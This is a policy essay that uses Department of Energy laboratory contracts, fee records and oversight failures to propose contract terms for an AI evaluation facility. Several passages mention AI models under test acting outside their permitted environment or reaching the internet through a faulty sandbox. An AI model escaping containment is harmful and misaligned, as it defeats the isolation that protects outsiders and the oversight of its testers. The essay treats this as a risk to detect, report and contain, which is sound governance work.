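GAO's *Department of Energy* (1997) traced the delay to a small saving. In early 1994 an engineer proposed installing monitoring wells near the reactor for a total of $15,000 to $30,000, but a joint team of laboratory and department officials gave them low priority. That November, staff from both organisations promised the county health authorities that the laboratory would install the wells. Senior managers said they had never heard of the promise, nobody tracked it, and a budget cut delayed the work until July 1996. Meanwhile, the laboratory relied on leak tests that did not measure evaporation accurately and on two wells in the wrong place.

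The department's yearly ratings were critical only for 1996. In 1994 and 1995 it consistently rated the operator Good or Excellent on environmental and reactor safety. For 1996 the operator rated itself Excellent on environment, safety and health, and the department lowered the score to reflect "marginal" performance. The category counted for only 7.5 percent of that year's evaluation. Officials carried out 48 safety and environmental reviews over three years, but the deputy head of the local office said it had never evaluated whether the laboratory was meeting the county's requirements.

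Federico Peña, who had become energy secretary in March, announced the dismissal on 1 May. The department had never before ended a contract on its own initiative in such circumstances, according to Government Executive's *DOE Cancels Lab Contract* (1997). Peña told GAO that he acted because of lax environmental monitoring and the loss of the community's trust, and that politicians' criticism had not influenced him. Bond, writing from inside the laboratory, attributes more of that year's events to politics and the department's internal problems.

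The dismissal seems harsh as a judgement on the operator alone, since the department had helped to postpone the wells. But it was a much stronger sanction than a fine. In the years around the dismissal, the department assessed $142,500 in penalties against Associated Universities and could not collect any of the money because of the exemption.

Peña said he was sending a message to the department's facilities nationwide. The message does not seem to have lasted, given what happened at Los Alamos in 2004. Other operators may have learned little from it because the main reason for the dismissal, lost public trust, did not point to a particular failure they could avoid. A new operator did not start until March 1998, so the laboratory had to keep running for ten months after its contractor was dismissed.

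### Fermilab's new contract

The department opened the Fermilab contract to competition after several years of poor performance under Fermi Research Alliance, a partnership of the University of Chicago and an association of research universities. The laboratory received a failing grade overall for fiscal year 2021. By 2024 it had risen to a B+, the lowest passing grade, but WTTW News' *Report Card Slams Budget Mismanagement, Safety Concerns at Fermilab* (2025) reported that it ranked last in all but one category among the ten laboratories under the same office. The department cut the operator's fee by more than $1 million that year.

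The Department of Energy asked for bids in January 2024 and chose Fermi Forward Discovery Group, which took over on 1 January 2025. The department's *Energy Department Awards New Contract* (2024) lists both old partners among its members, joined by two companies, Amentum and Longenecker. Anonymous whistleblowers complained that the department had reinstated the old operator under another name. A department spokesperson replied that Fermi Forward was a different legal entity with different partners and commitments.

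Both descriptions are accurate. A competition can bring in missing skills, and James Decker, a former department official, thought the two companies had probably teamed up for that reason. But if the parent companies of a poorly rated operator can win again with new partners, the threat of losing the contract is weaker than it looks.

The first grades under the new operator are of little help in judging the change. WTTW News' *National Lab Report Cards Earn Argonne and Fermilab Millions in Fees* (2026) reported that the grades for project management and contractor leadership each rose from C+ to B, while the overall grade remained B+. The new operator had run the laboratory for only nine months of that fiscal year. Decker warned that serious problems take a long time to fix, partly because people who have worked somewhere for thirty years see no reason to change.

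### The cost of changing operator

Fermilab's change of contractor took a year from the request for bids to the takeover, and more than three years from the end of the year that earned the failing grade. Under the Department of Energy's *Prime Contract No. 89243024CSC000002* (2025), the department reimbursed the incoming team's handover costs but paid no fee for that work. To discourage the winner from replacing the managers it had promised, the contract also puts up to $300,000 of fee at risk each time the contractor removes one before October 2026.

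At the example facility, about ten evaluations would fall within a three-month handover. If the disruption halved output, five of them, worth $7.5 million at the average price, would be late. The operator will know that a sponsor may not be able to wait if it has to test a model before release.

An end date also gives the operator a reason to lobby. The government alleged that Sandia Corporation, the Lockheed Martin subsidiary that then ran the Sandia laboratories, used federal contract money between 2008 and 2012 to lobby Congress and officials for a contract extension without competition. In August 2015 the Justice Department announced that the company would pay almost $4.8 million to settle the allegations, with no finding of liability. The case still shows that, under cost reimbursement, a sponsor risks paying for a campaign against its own plan to seek other bids. A Honeywell subsidiary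 won the later competition and took over in 2017.

These costs are a reason to use removal rarely, but the contract should still allow it. The sponsor also needs a milder option. The Fermilab contract lets the department take specific work away from the operator and contract for it directly. The clause mainly serves to give work to small businesses, but an AI sponsor could adapt it to move cyber tests to another tester while the operator continues the biology tests.

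### Clauses for an AI evaluation facility

A lawyer would need to turn the following wording into a contract. The time limits are proposals.

1. **Harm to outsiders.** *If a test harms anyone outside the facility, the operator's insurance pays first and the sponsor pays the rest, up to a fixed ceiling. The sponsor may recover its money if the operator's managers acted in bad faith or ignored a written safety order.* Price-Anderson provides a model for the order of payment, but covering damage by an AI model is new. Victims should not have to work out whether the operator, the developer or a software supplier caused the fault, which was unclear even to the companies involved in some of the 2026 incidents. The sponsor can settle the developer's share in the agreement that gives the facility access to the model.

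2. **Notice of incidents.** *The operator tells the sponsor within one hour of the first sign that a model has acted outside its permitted environment. It warns affected outsiders and the developer within 24 hours, even if the facts are incomplete, and sends the sponsor a written account within seven days.* Fermilab's assurance clause asks for "timely and appropriate communication" and gives no number of hours. The department sets deadlines for reporting accidents in a separate order, so time limits themselves are familiar. The trigger is new, and it matters because an operator that may wait until it has confirmed an incident can wait a long time.

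3. **Subcontractors.** *Anyone who builds, hosts or monitors a test environment accepts the same duties on isolation, notice and records, and lets the sponsor inspect its logs directly.* Federal fines for nuclear safety already reach subcontractors and suppliers. Passing the duty down is not enough, however, because somebody has to check. GAO's *Department of Energy's Contract Management for the National Nuclear Security Administration* found that the department had not ensured that operators audited more than $3.4 billion in subcontract costs. Direct access to a supplier's logs would let an AI sponsor check without relying on the operator.

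4. **Data and test records.** *The sponsor owns the test questions, transcripts, logs, scores and draft findings from the moment anyone creates them, and holds its own up-to-date copy. The developer keeps its model and its trade secrets.* Energy Department contracts generally make the records an operator produces government property. The separate copy is an addition for AI testing, where the record of what an agent did may exist only in a log that the operator controls. Hazardous material, such as working instructions for a pathogen, needs tighter storage and a date for destruction.

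5. **Insurance.** *The operator carries insurance that expressly covers damage by a model under test, and tells the sponsor at once if the insurer cancels or narrows it.* Price-Anderson lets the department require insurance, and the Jefferson Lab draft has a clause on it. A policy for this risk is new and may be hard to buy. The sponsor would normally reimburse the premium, so the policy would not punish a careless operator, but an insurer that asked to see the isolation tests before quoting a price would provide a useful outside check. If no insurer will offer cover, the sponsor should know that before the first test.

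6. **Length and renewal.** *The contract lasts three years. The operator can earn up to two more, one at a time, and may not spend contract money on lobbying for an extension.* Fermilab's contract runs for five years, and strong performance could add ten, according to Physics World's *US Department of Energy announces new Fermilab contractor*. That suits a laboratory that builds particle accelerators over decades. AI testing methods change faster, but a contract of only one year would drive away staff and keep managers busy with the next bid. The lobbying ban has a model in the Jefferson Lab draft.

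7. **Grounds for removal.** *The sponsor may remove the operator if it hides an incident, changes a risk finding to please a developer, runs a test after an order to stop, or leaves the same serious containment fault open past two agreed deadlines. For lesser failures the sponsor may move a category of tests to another organisation.* The special right to end the University of California's Los Alamos contract, added in 1997, is a partial model for performance grounds. The ground about findings is new. Written grounds tell the operator what to avoid, and they make it harder for officials to remove it because they dislike an accurate report. For the same reason, the sponsor should have to publish its grounds when it uses this clause.

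8. **Handover.** *The operator keeps a current handover plan and works alongside its successor for three months at cost. Staff may move to the new operator. The sponsor can transfer every subcontract and every agreement for access to a model.* Most of this has a precedent, including the right to transfer subcontracts, which is in Fermilab's contract. The access agreements are the new part and probably the most important, because an operator that holds them in its own name could leave its successor with a building and no models to test. The successor should also replace every password and access key on its first day. Once a year the sponsor should ask an outside tester to repeat one old evaluation using only the sponsor's copies of the records. If the tester can't do it, the sponsor is not yet able to replace its operator, whatever end date the contract gives.

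## Setting the operator's fee

Replacing an operator takes a year or more, so a sponsor also needs a reward or penalty that it can use more often. The Energy Department uses the fee, which it sets every year. It pays operators nearly all the available money nearly every year, and takes most of it away only after a disaster.

### One year at Los Alamos

The latest complete fee cycle at Los Alamos ran from October 2024 to September 2025. A plan agreed beforehand divided about $28.5 million of award fee among six goals (NNSA, 2024). The plan describes safety as an "essential and implicit" part of all the work, but only one goal, "mission enablement", includes a specific safety objective. That goal also covers security, finance, legal work, computing, emergency planning and purchasing.

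NNSA gave the operator, Triad, feedback twice during the year. It drew on its own inspections, outside audits, Triad's contractor assurance system and Triad's self-assessment. At the end of the year, Triad could ask to meet the official who sets the fee. The dollar figures in the plan are guidelines, and that official may depart from them.

NNSA's *Performance Evaluation Report* (2025) gave these ratings on 12 December 2025. The amounts follow from the percentages.

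| Goal | Share of award fee | Rating | Paid | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | 35% | Very Good | 90% | $9.0 million |
| Global nuclear security | 10% | Excellent | 93% | $2.6 million |
| Science and technology | 10% | Excellent | 98% | $2.8 million |
| Mission enablement, including safety | 15% | Very Good | 85% | $3.6 million |
| Construction and infrastructure | 15% | Good | 75% | $3.2 million |
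| Leadership | 15% | Excellent | 93% | $4.0 million |
| Overall | 100% | Very Good | 89% | $25.2 million |

The 85 percent for mission enablement looks generous. NNSA found that Triad had robust safety programmes but workers applied them inconsistently, which led to a high number of incidents across the site. Some people received electric shocks because of lapses in the procedure for isolating equipment before work. NNSA still concluded that "no significant issues in performance existed" under this goal.

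Even a much lower mark would have cost Triad little. If NNSA had paid 50 percent for mission enablement, Triad would have lost another $1.5 million, and its overall score would have fallen from 89 to 83 percent, which is still Very Good. The plan allows officials to limit the overall rating after a significant safety or security event but does not require them to.

The leadership rating should worry a sponsor that depends on prompt reports. NNSA rated Triad's leadership Excellent, even though it found that Triad was late to tell local overseers about drone incursions, an impaired security officer and unplanned releases that Triad had to report to the state. NNSA also found that Triad's efforts to improve its assurance system had not consistently produced something NNSA could rely on. An AI sponsor should not let good strategic planning make up for late notice of an incident.

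The rating also affects only about half of the operator's fee. Robbins (2024), in *Fiscal Year (FY) 2024 Award Fee Determination*, listed Triad's fee for the previous year as $25.4 million of a possible $27.8 million in award fee, plus $25.1 million in fixed fee. Triad received a 91 percent rating but 95 percent of the total available fee.

Several department and contractor officials told GAO that extra contract years are perhaps the most valuable incentive, because another year of work brings in far more revenue than the fee. Under older NNSA contracts, an operator generally earned an extra year by scoring Very Good or better on four of six goals, with no goal rated Satisfactory or lower.

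NNSA has since moved towards options, which let it extend a contract when it chooses. It exercised five one-year options for Triad at once, extending the contract to November 2028, according to Defense Daily's *LANL Prime Is Latest To Have Entire Option Package Picked Up*. This gave the laboratory stability, but NNSA gave up the chance to make Triad earn each extension separately.

### The Office of Science's formula

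The department's Office of Science, which sponsors ten laboratories, relies less on an official's discretion. Its method appears in the Department of Energy's *Performance Evaluation and Measurement Plan* (2025) for Jefferson Lab:

1. Officials grade eight goals from F to A+, on a scale from 0 to 4.3.
2. They combine three goals into a science score and four into an operations score. Safety, health and the environment make up 30 percent of the operations score.
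3. The eighth goal, leadership, then counts for a quarter of each final score.
4. The science score sets the percentage of the fee. An A- earns 94 percent and an A+ earns all of it.
5. The operations score can only reduce that amount. A score of B+ or better leaves it unchanged.

Officials told GAO that they don't pay more for operations graded above B+ because they want operators to put savings into science instead of improving systems that already work. This is a sensible way to treat safety, because an operator earns nothing extra by making a good record look perfect.

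However, averaging weakens the threshold. If every other score were 3.4, the top of the B+ range, the safety grade could fall to 2.0, a C, and the final operations score would still round to 3.1, a B+. The plan defines a C as significantly missing expectations in many respects. The formula would still not reduce the fee, although the department could make a separate deduction.

WTTW News reported that for fiscal year 2025 Argonne's operator earned 94 percent of its fee, or $6 million, and Fermilab's earned 91 percent, or about $3.5 million. The DOE Office of Science's *Argonne National Laboratory FY 2025 Report Card* gives Argonne a B+ for safety in a year when it had several serious incidents with reactive chemicals and made errors in describing radioactive waste. The office's *Brookhaven National Laboratory FY 2025 Report Card* also gives Brookhaven a B+ for safety, but a B for leadership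 and for business systems.

### Eleven years of high ratings

These payments are typical. GAO's 2019 audit covered 21 of the department's 22 management and operating contracts from fiscal year 2006 to 2016. Across 239 yearly evaluations, the median payment was 94 percent of the available award and incentive fees, and the mean was 90 percent. Operators also received 76 of the 83 extra contract years they could have earned.

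Newspapers have reported a lower average of 86 percent over a decade. That figure probably describes the weapons sites, since the unweighted average of GAO's yearly percentages for NNSA's contracts is 85 percent.

On the federal scale, an operator that only meets its contract receives no more than half of the award fee. A median of 94 percent would mean that the typical operator exceeded almost all of its significant targets, year after year, which is hard to believe. High ratings do not prove that officials were too lenient, however, because the department hires experienced operators and some of them may deserve those ratings.

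The ratings also do little to distinguish one operator from another. Exchange Monitor's *Most NNSA primes get high performance marks for fiscal 2025* lists percentages for seven weapons sites, all between 89 and 92. Specific milestones separated operators more clearly. Savannah River's operator earned only about $13 million of a possible $32 million tied to such milestones, yet its overall rating was Very Good.

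One reason is that strong results on other goals can offset a bad one. GAO found nine occasions from 2013 to 2016 when an NNSA operator received a rating of Satisfactory or worse on at least one goal. In eight of them, the operator's overall rating was still Good or Very Good. The operator of the Y-12 weapons plant received more than half of its award fee for 2012, the year when trespassers broke in.

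Officials can correct for this with deductions outside the yearly rating, but they have used them unevenly. The operator of the national oil reserve lost $3.2 million after a subcontractor's worker died in 2011, and $50,000 after a dog died of heat stress in 2013. Lawrence Berkeley's operator lost $56,910 for a series of electrical safety incidents. An operator could hardly have predicted these amounts, which makes the deductions a weaker deterrent.

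Operators received half or less of their award and incentive fees in only three cases. Lawrence Livermore's operator received 50 percent after an inspection and a mock attack in 2008 exposed serious weaknesses in the guard force and the protection of classified material. The other two cases followed the 2014 release at the waste plant.

The waste plant's operator received 6.9 percent of its available fee for fiscal year 2014, after deductions for the release and an unrelated truck fire. It would have received much more based on its ratings alone. The Department of Energy's *FY14 NWP Fee Scorecards* rated the operator's safety performance Satisfactory and awarded half of the money set aside for it.

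### The 2014 cut at Los Alamos

The operator of Los Alamos, which had packed the drum, lost far more money. The Los Angeles Times' *Los Alamos lab contractor loses $57 million over nuclear waste accident* (2015) reported that the operator received $6.25 million of a possible $63.4 million. GAO's figures show that the sum included fixed fee and that the cut happened in two stages, although the Project On Government Oversight described the whole sum as award fee.

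NNSA first gave the operator 0 percent for operations and infrastructure, 30 percent for science and for leadership, and 80 percent or more for the two goals covering the laboratory's main missions. Under these ratings, the operator would have received $18.2 million of roughly $40 million in award fee. The department then declared a "first-degree" performance failure and took back all of that award fee, along with about $17 million of fixed fee. The operator kept only $6.3 million, the fixed fee for other federal agencies' work, which NNSA said it could not revoke.

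Without the second stage, the operator would have kept about $42 million in a year when its mistake had closed the country's only repository for this kind of waste. A sponsor cannot count on a weighted rating to punish a catastrophic failure, so the contract needs to give the sponsor a separate power to take back the fee.

NNSA also refused the operator an extra contract year and revoked one it had already granted. Two years earlier, the operator had scored 68 percent for 2012 when it needed 80 percent to earn a year, but the deciding official granted the year anyway with a handwritten change. NNSA later said this recognised the operator's "acceptance of full responsibility and accountability for problems". The plutonium pause and the drum accident followed within two years. Rewarding an operator for promptly admitting a fault is sensible, but NNSA rewarded this one for accepting blame after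 a poor year.

The operator eventually lost all its extra contract years. NNSA estimated that the last seven would have brought about $17 billion in work and up to $500 million in fees, many times the $57 million fee cut. Fee cuts on this scale can punish an operator but cannot pay for the damage. The two operators together lost $64.8 million in fees for 2014, about 10 percent of what GAO expected the recovery to cost taxpayers.

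It is unclear how much the cut improved safety. GAO wrote that all three punished operators received at least three-quarters of their fees the following year. But the Los Alamos operator earned 74 percent of its award fee for 2015, then lost another $7.7 million over an electrical explosion and an incident with highly enriched uranium, which left it with about 54 percent.

### Paying for what the sponsor can measure

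The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom analysed another problem with performance fees in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991), and stricter marking would not solve it. Suppose an operator divides its staff's time between a task the sponsor can measure, such as finishing evaluations on time, and one it can't, such as looking for reasons why a result might be wrong. An hour on either task costs the operator the same.

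If the sponsor pays a bonus only for the first task, the operator earns more by moving time to it from the second. In the simplest version of the model, even a small bonus leads the operator to stop doing the second task entirely. To get effort on both tasks, the sponsor would have to reward an extra hour on each equally, which it can't do if it can't measure one of them.

Holmström and Milgrom concluded that the best bonus in such a case may be zero. The sponsor should pay a fixed amount and rely on people's willingness to do a reasonable amount of good work. This assumes that the tasks compete for the same time and that people will do some of the unmeasured work without a bonus. Both assumptions seem plausible at an AI evaluation facility. An engineer who could finish a report today could also spend the day checking whether a broken tool spoiled the test, and researchers who turned down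 a developer's salary probably care whether their findings are right.

They also suggested dividing jobs by how easily the sponsor can measure them. A sponsor could pay a bonus to the company that keeps the facility's computers running but not to the people who read transcripts.

A bonus can also lead people to falsify the measurement it is based on. This happened in the mid-2000s at three nuclear plants owned by the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power company. The Shaw Group, a construction and engineering firm, did maintenance and building work there under a contract that paid bonuses for low injury rates. Shaw's safety manager hid injuries or made them look minor. Federal prosecutors presented evidence of more than 80 injuries he had failed to record properly, including broken bones and torn ligaments.

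Shaw collected more than $2.5 million in safety bonuses and later paid $6.2 million to settle the government's claims. In 2013 a judge sentenced the manager to six and a half years in prison. The manager's fraud shows that NNSA officials were right to worry in 2007 that rewarding fewer accidents would lead to fewer reports, though one case cannot show how common such behaviour is. A sponsor that paid an AI facility for having few containment failures would create the same temptation, and the failures would be easier to hide than injuries.

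### What a reported fault costs the example facility

Suppose the example facility's sponsor ties half of the $1.2 million fee to finishing 40 evaluations on time. Each on-time evaluation then earns the operator $15,000. An engineer finds that the sandbox may have let a model reach the internet. Investigating properly would make three evaluations late, and the operator would lose $45,000 of its fee. The sponsor reimburses salaries during the delay, so the operator loses nothing else.

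The operator could instead fix the setting quietly and carry on. Suppose that if the sponsor finds out, the operator forfeits the other half of the fee, $600,000. If *p* is the chance of being caught, hiding the fault costs $600,000 × *p* on average. Reporting is cheaper only if

$600,000 × *p* > $45,000, or *p* > 7.5 percent.

To achieve a 7.5 percent chance of detection, a sponsor mainly needs to sample enough test records. But the required chance is higher for more serious faults. If an investigation would delay ten evaluations, the operator would lose $150,000 by reporting, and the chance of detection would have to exceed 25 percent. For a ten-month stoppage that delayed 33 evaluations, it would have to exceed 82.5 percent. The fee would therefore do least to encourage the operator to report the faults that the sponsor most needs to know about.

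Putting the whole $1.2 million at risk would halve these percentages, but the longest stoppage would still require a 41 percent chance of detection. Not charging the operator for the delay would be more effective. If a reported fault excused every late evaluation it caused, the operator would lose no fee by reporting it, and even a small chance of being caught would make concealment a worse choice than reporting.

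The calculation leaves out important motives. Many people would report the fault because it was the right thing to do, and an operator that hid it could lose its contract and reputation as well as its fee. But managers may expect that nobody will find out. Although $45,000 is a small sum for a nonprofit with a $60 million budget, it could be a large part of the money that managers are free to spend. Managers may also have bonuses that depend on deadlines, so the contract should bar the operator from basing anyone's pay on how many evaluations finish on time.

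Anthropic discovered one of its 2026 incidents about seven months after it happened. By then a sponsor might have closed the year and paid the fee, so the sponsor should keep the right to reclaim a fee for at least three years. NNSA set a partial precedent in 2014 when it revoked a contract year it had already granted.

### Other ways to set the fee

The sponsor can avoid paying for output in several ways. The comparison below assumes that the operator finds the same fault and that the available fee is still $1.2 million, except in arrangements with no fee.

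| Arrangement | Fee lost by delaying three evaluations | Fee lost if caught hiding the fault | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half the fee for evaluations on time | $45,000 | $600,000 | Penalises the operator for stopping |
| Fixed fee | None | None | Gives the sponsor no financial penalty |
| No fee | None | None | Leaves the operator without reserves |
| Fee for quality of process | None, if the operator follows the procedure | Up to $1.2 million | Depends on officials' judgement |
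| Fixed fee with deductions for concealment | None | Up to $1.2 million | Rewards an operator that never looks for faults |

A fixed fee alone best fits Holmström and Milgrom's theory. It also makes budgeting easy, and the department has used it for some contracts in years when the operator was changing. But the operator would receive the same amount whether it reported faults or hid them, so the sponsor's only leverage would be the threat of removing it.

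The contract for the Bettis and Knolls laboratories, which develop reactors for the US Navy, shows that a management contract can work without an award fee. Instead, the sponsor reviews a yearly programme of technical work with its own list of deliverables. GAO left this contract out of its figures because it had no comparable yearly performance reports, so outsiders cannot easily tell whether these laboratories perform better than those whose operators can earn an award fee. A sponsor that drops the award fee should still publish a yearly evaluation.

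Having no fee would be harder for a new nonprofit, because it needs some money for costs that the government will not reimburse and would have no reserve for a bad year. Nonprofit operators do not necessarily accept low fees. A University of California executive said that removing the profit-seeking mindset from Los Alamos was key to keeping the university in its management, according to Defense Daily's *Returning Nuke Weapons Lab to Non-Profit Structure Key in Big Contract Win*. Yet Triad, the nonprofit team that took over, could earn up to $52.9 million in fiscal year 2024, about six times the university's maximum in 2003.

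A fee for quality of process would reward the work that an on-time bonus discourages. The sponsor could check whether staff verified isolation before every run, read the agreed share of transcripts, completed their back-checks and fixed known faults by the deadline. These are still measurements, so staff might complete the steps without paying attention. Broad judgements about culture or leadership would be harder to game but easier to inflate. NNSA tried rating some operators on seven leadership factors in 2017, and a MITRE study cited by GAO found that the method lacked measurable standards and would be highly subjective.

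If the sponsor made deductions only for concealment, the operator could lose its whole fee for hiding an honest mistake but would lose nothing if it reported the mistake. The department usually deducts money for the problems themselves. It did so at Idaho National Laboratory for seven of the eleven years in GAO's study, for reasons that ranged from fires to poor work planning. The contract would need to define concealment by facts that the sponsor can check, namely that the deadline for notice passed and that someone at the operator knew about the fault or an alert had recorded it.

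If an operator loses money only for concealing problems, its managers may prefer weak monitoring and short log files, because the operator cannot conceal a problem it has never noticed. It therefore makes sense to combine the deduction with a small payment for process, such as thorough monitoring and logging, so that the operator also has a reason to look for problems.

Dropping performance pay would have a drawback, because fees hold senior managers' attention. The sponsor reimburses nearly everything else, so the fee is one of the few sums the operator's parent organisation can gain or lose each year. The parent's board would probably hear about the loss of a million dollars in fees, even though it may never see a critical paragraph in an evaluation.

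There is little evidence that this attention leads to lasting improvement. WTTW News reported that Fermilab's operator lost about $1 million in fees in 2023 and more than $1 million in 2024, so the first cut evidently did not solve the problems. Fermilab's grades improved in 2025, but only after a new operator took over. A sponsor could also get a board's attention by publishing its evaluation and requiring the board's chair to answer it in person.

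For the example facility, a reasonable arrangement would be a fixed fee of $900,000 and a further $300,000 for quality of process, with nothing tied to the number of evaluations finished. The sponsor could reclaim the whole $1.2 million for concealment. The sponsor would also publish late evaluations and the reasons for them, so that a slow operator could not blame safety for unrelated delays. The process payment is large enough for managers to notice, but small enough that losing it would not threaten anyone's job.

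The sponsor should watch how the operator behaves around the date when the sponsor sets the fee. If fault reports fall in the last quarter and rise again after the sponsor pays, or if the operator never stops a test close to a deadline, staff are probably protecting the fee. Another warning sign is a process rating that stays above 90 percent in a year when outsiders find a serious fault before the operator does.

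## Checking the operator's work

A sponsor can punish concealment only if somebody has a fair chance of discovering it. The Energy Department relies on five bodies to check an operator's work: the operator, the department's office at the site, an independent inspection office within the department, the inspector general and an outside safety board. In July 2012, three peace activists cut through the fences at the Y-12 weapons plant in Tennessee and reached a building full of highly enriched uranium. In the months before the break-in, the first three of these bodies had all produced reassuring reports about the plant's security.

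### Five layers of oversight

The operator's contractor assurance system records more problems than anyone above the operator sees, because the operator's staff do the work and are there when problems occur. In fiscal year 2024, the contractor cleaning up part of Hanford, a former plutonium site in Washington state, recorded 2,734 issues, according to GAO. The federal site office tracked 346 issues for that contractor. The cleanup programme's headquarters tracked 24 for all of Hanford's cleanup contractors over two years. Some filtering is necessary, since headquarters could do little with thousands of reports, but it means that whoever grades an issue largely decides who hears about it.

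The site office has the most power from day to day. Its facility representatives are federal employees who watch nuclear work in person instead of reading about it. The office can demand a plan to correct problems or have work stopped under the contract, and its opinion of the contractor's work helps determine the contractor's fee.

The independent office, Enterprise Assessments, inspects the contractors and the federal officials who oversee them. It doesn't manage any site or write policy. Its review guide, *Contractor Assurance System* (Department of Energy, 2026), tells inspectors to check whether a contractor finds problems, corrects them and stops them from recurring. The inspector general audits the department and investigates crimes, usually after an event or a complaint.

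Congress created the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (DNFSB) outside the Department of Energy in 1988 because of concerns about how well the department protected workers and the public. Sosson (2026), in *Overview of the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board*, says the board's task is to give the energy secretary independent analysis, advice and recommendations, and describes the secretary as both "operator and regulator" of these facilities. The board therefore advises someone responsible for both production and the rules that slow it down.

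| Layer | What it sees | What it can compel |
|---|---|---|
| Operator's assurance system | Nearly all the work, though staff choose what to record | Its own staff must stop, repair or retrain |
| Sponsor's site office | The work it has time to watch, plus the operator's reports | A correction plan or a stoppage, through the contract |
| Independent office in the department | Selected sites and topics, in depth | Cooperation with inspections; line managers decide on repairs |
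| Inspector general | Records and witnesses, mostly after the event | Evidence, but no repairs |
| Outside safety board | Daily work where it has resident inspectors, if the department grants access | A public answer to a formal recommendation, but no repairs |

If each of five layers of oversight only reads the report from the layer below, together they give much less protection than five independent checks would. That is roughly what happened at Y-12.

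### The Y-12 break-in

*Inquiry into the Security Breach at the National Nuclear Security Administration's Y-12* (Department of Energy Office of Inspector General, 2012) is the fullest account of the breach. Early on 28 July the intruders set off several alarms. One guard checked with a movable camera, which the rules did not allow for this purpose, and missed the intruders even though the camera showed them. Another guard silenced an alarm without looking outside. Guards who heard hammering on the wall assumed it came from maintenance workers. The first officer to drive up noticed the intruders only when they approached his vehicle to surrender.

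Y-12 planned to spend about $150 million on security in the year of the intrusion, but a fixed camera covering the area had not worked for about six months. Another device had a feature that would probably have revealed the intruders as soon as they entered the security zone, had it been working. Nobody knew how long the feature had been faulty, because staff tested only whether the device sent a signal.

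Federal officials knew about the broken equipment. They and the contractor received a daily list of it, but nobody worked out what the faults meant in combination. When investigators asked why they had let the repair backlog grow, officials replied that they could no longer intervene under NNSA's system of contractor self-assessment. They believed they could not insist on a repair if the contractor had identified the fault and arranged a substitute, such as sending a guard to look. One said he had been told not to evaluate "how" the contractor worked, only whether it accomplished the mission. The inspector general later told Congress that site officials called this approach "eyes on, hands off" (Friedman (2013), in *Nuclear Security*).

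The officials had an obvious reason to blame the policy. The inspector general recommended that NNSA clarify its local office's authority, which suggests that the rules were unclear and perhaps did not forbid intervention. But even if the rules allowed it, that makes little practical difference, because officials who believe they aren't allowed to intervene won't.

The good ratings all came from the contractors' assessments of themselves. The site office based its quarterly reports on those assessments, and NNSA based its high marks on the quarterly reports. Senior officials considered Y-12 one of the better sites in the complex. In May 2012 the department's independent inspectors found that the systems gave a high probability of detecting intruders, but they had reviewed only the alarms. In July the alarms went off, but the cameras and the guards failed.

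Government investigators had also warned NNSA and Y-12's managers about lax security at least two years earlier, according to the Project On Government Oversight's *Extensive oversight of nuclear weapons facilities*, which cites the Washington Post.

A month after the break-in, the department sent inspectors to test the guards. The night before a written test, an inspector found a copy of it, with the answers, in a guard's patrol vehicle. According to the Department of Energy Office of Inspector General's *Review of the Compromise of Security Test Materials* (2012), the inspectors had sent the draft test to the contractor for comment because federal officials at the site often lacked the detailed knowledge to review it. A contractor manager passed it on, and within a day or so supervisors were circulating it as a study aid. They denied any intent to cheat, which the inspector general found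 hard to believe.

NNSA blamed one contractor official's misuse of a confidential document and denied that its oversight policy had contributed. The inspector general's explanation is better, because with a knowledgeable federal reviewer, NNSA would not have needed to send the contractor its own exam. An AI sponsor could easily repeat the mistake. If none of its officials understand how a sandbox works, they will have to ask the operator to design the test of its own sandbox.

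### Assurance systems in 2026

In August 2026 GAO published the results of a nearly two-year audit of assurance systems in the department's cleanup programme, which spends about 95 percent of its $8 billion budget on contracts. The audit examined three contracts, at Hanford, Idaho National Laboratory and Los Alamos, worth about $18.5 billion in total. Three contracts cannot represent the whole department, and these cover cleanup rather than research, but the programme depends on self-assessment in the same way as the laboratories.

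GAO asked how the three federal site offices knew whether their contractors' systems worked. In the latest declarations available, covering 2021 and 2022, the Hanford and Idaho offices called the systems effective. Neither office defined "effective" or listed criteria, and GAO could not work out how they had reached their conclusions. The Los Alamos office made no overall judgement. It had hired an outside reviewer and reported that the contractor lacked effective ways to find its own significant problems. Los Alamos therefore looks the worst of the three, but this may only be because its office checked more thoroughly.

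Events at the sites give reason to doubt the favourable declarations.

- **Hanford.** In January 2024 the contractor reviewed 33 of its own issues from the two most serious grades. It had improperly closed and insufficiently documented 13 of them, or 39 percent. If the sample was random, the true share was probably between a quarter and a little over half.
- **Idaho.** The contractor recorded 15 radiological events in eight months, most of them during routine work. Workers had, for example, gone without radiation badges or ignored marked boundaries. A local official pointed out that one could call the system effective for spotting the trend, or ineffective because it took 15 events to do so.
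- **Los Alamos.** A 2023 review found that staff were reluctant to enter issues and that managers pressed for low grades. In the same year the contractor discovered that people were handling nuclear material without proper qualifications. The resulting stoppage delayed waste disposal and cleanup by 90 days.

To its credit, the Hanford contractor itself found that it had closed issues improperly. However, its review came up to two years after some of them, and once staff mark a serious fault as closed, it no longer gets attention.

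A larger study suggests that these sites are not unusual. In 2024 Enterprise Assessments examined a representative sample of about 4,000 issues from nine sites and concluded that contractors had mishandled 25 percent of them. Four contractors had filed hundreds of violations of nuclear safety requirements as suggestions or optional improvements, and so fixed them late or not at all. This is stronger evidence than the Hanford review because the sample was over a hundred times larger and outsiders judged it. A check of closed serious issues would also miss violations filed this way, because they were never graded as serious.

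Headquarters had not followed its schedule for assessing site offices since 2020. Its officials did not know about the 15 events at Idaho, although the contractor had entered them in a departmental database and the site office said it had sent headquarters a report. Headquarters' list of issues for 2024 and 2025 included none at Idaho.

Staffing explains part of this. The cleanup programme's federal workforce fell from 1,272 to 856 between fiscal years 2023 and 2025, and by the end of that period 62 percent of the posts at its Los Alamos office were vacant. Officials told GAO that they expect to depend more on contractors' systems as a result. That is understandable but mistaken, because contractors' self-assessments deserve more trust only when someone has time to test them.

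### Whether anyone lost money

GAO found no case between fiscal years 2022 and 2024 in which one of the three contractors lost any of its fee over a poor assurance system, and officials at the sites could not recall one.

At Idaho, the assurance system was part of broader rating categories worth between $1 million and $5.2 million a year, on a contract averaging about $430 million. The equivalent category at Los Alamos was worth about $278,000 in 2022, or about 0.1 percent of the contractor's annual funding. For 2023, officials there listed greater participation in the assurance system as one of the contractor's strengths, but a review the contractor commissioned that year found that its managers had not properly embraced the system. Hanford officials said they had added assurance to the 2025 fee plan, but GAO found no mention of it in the fee language.

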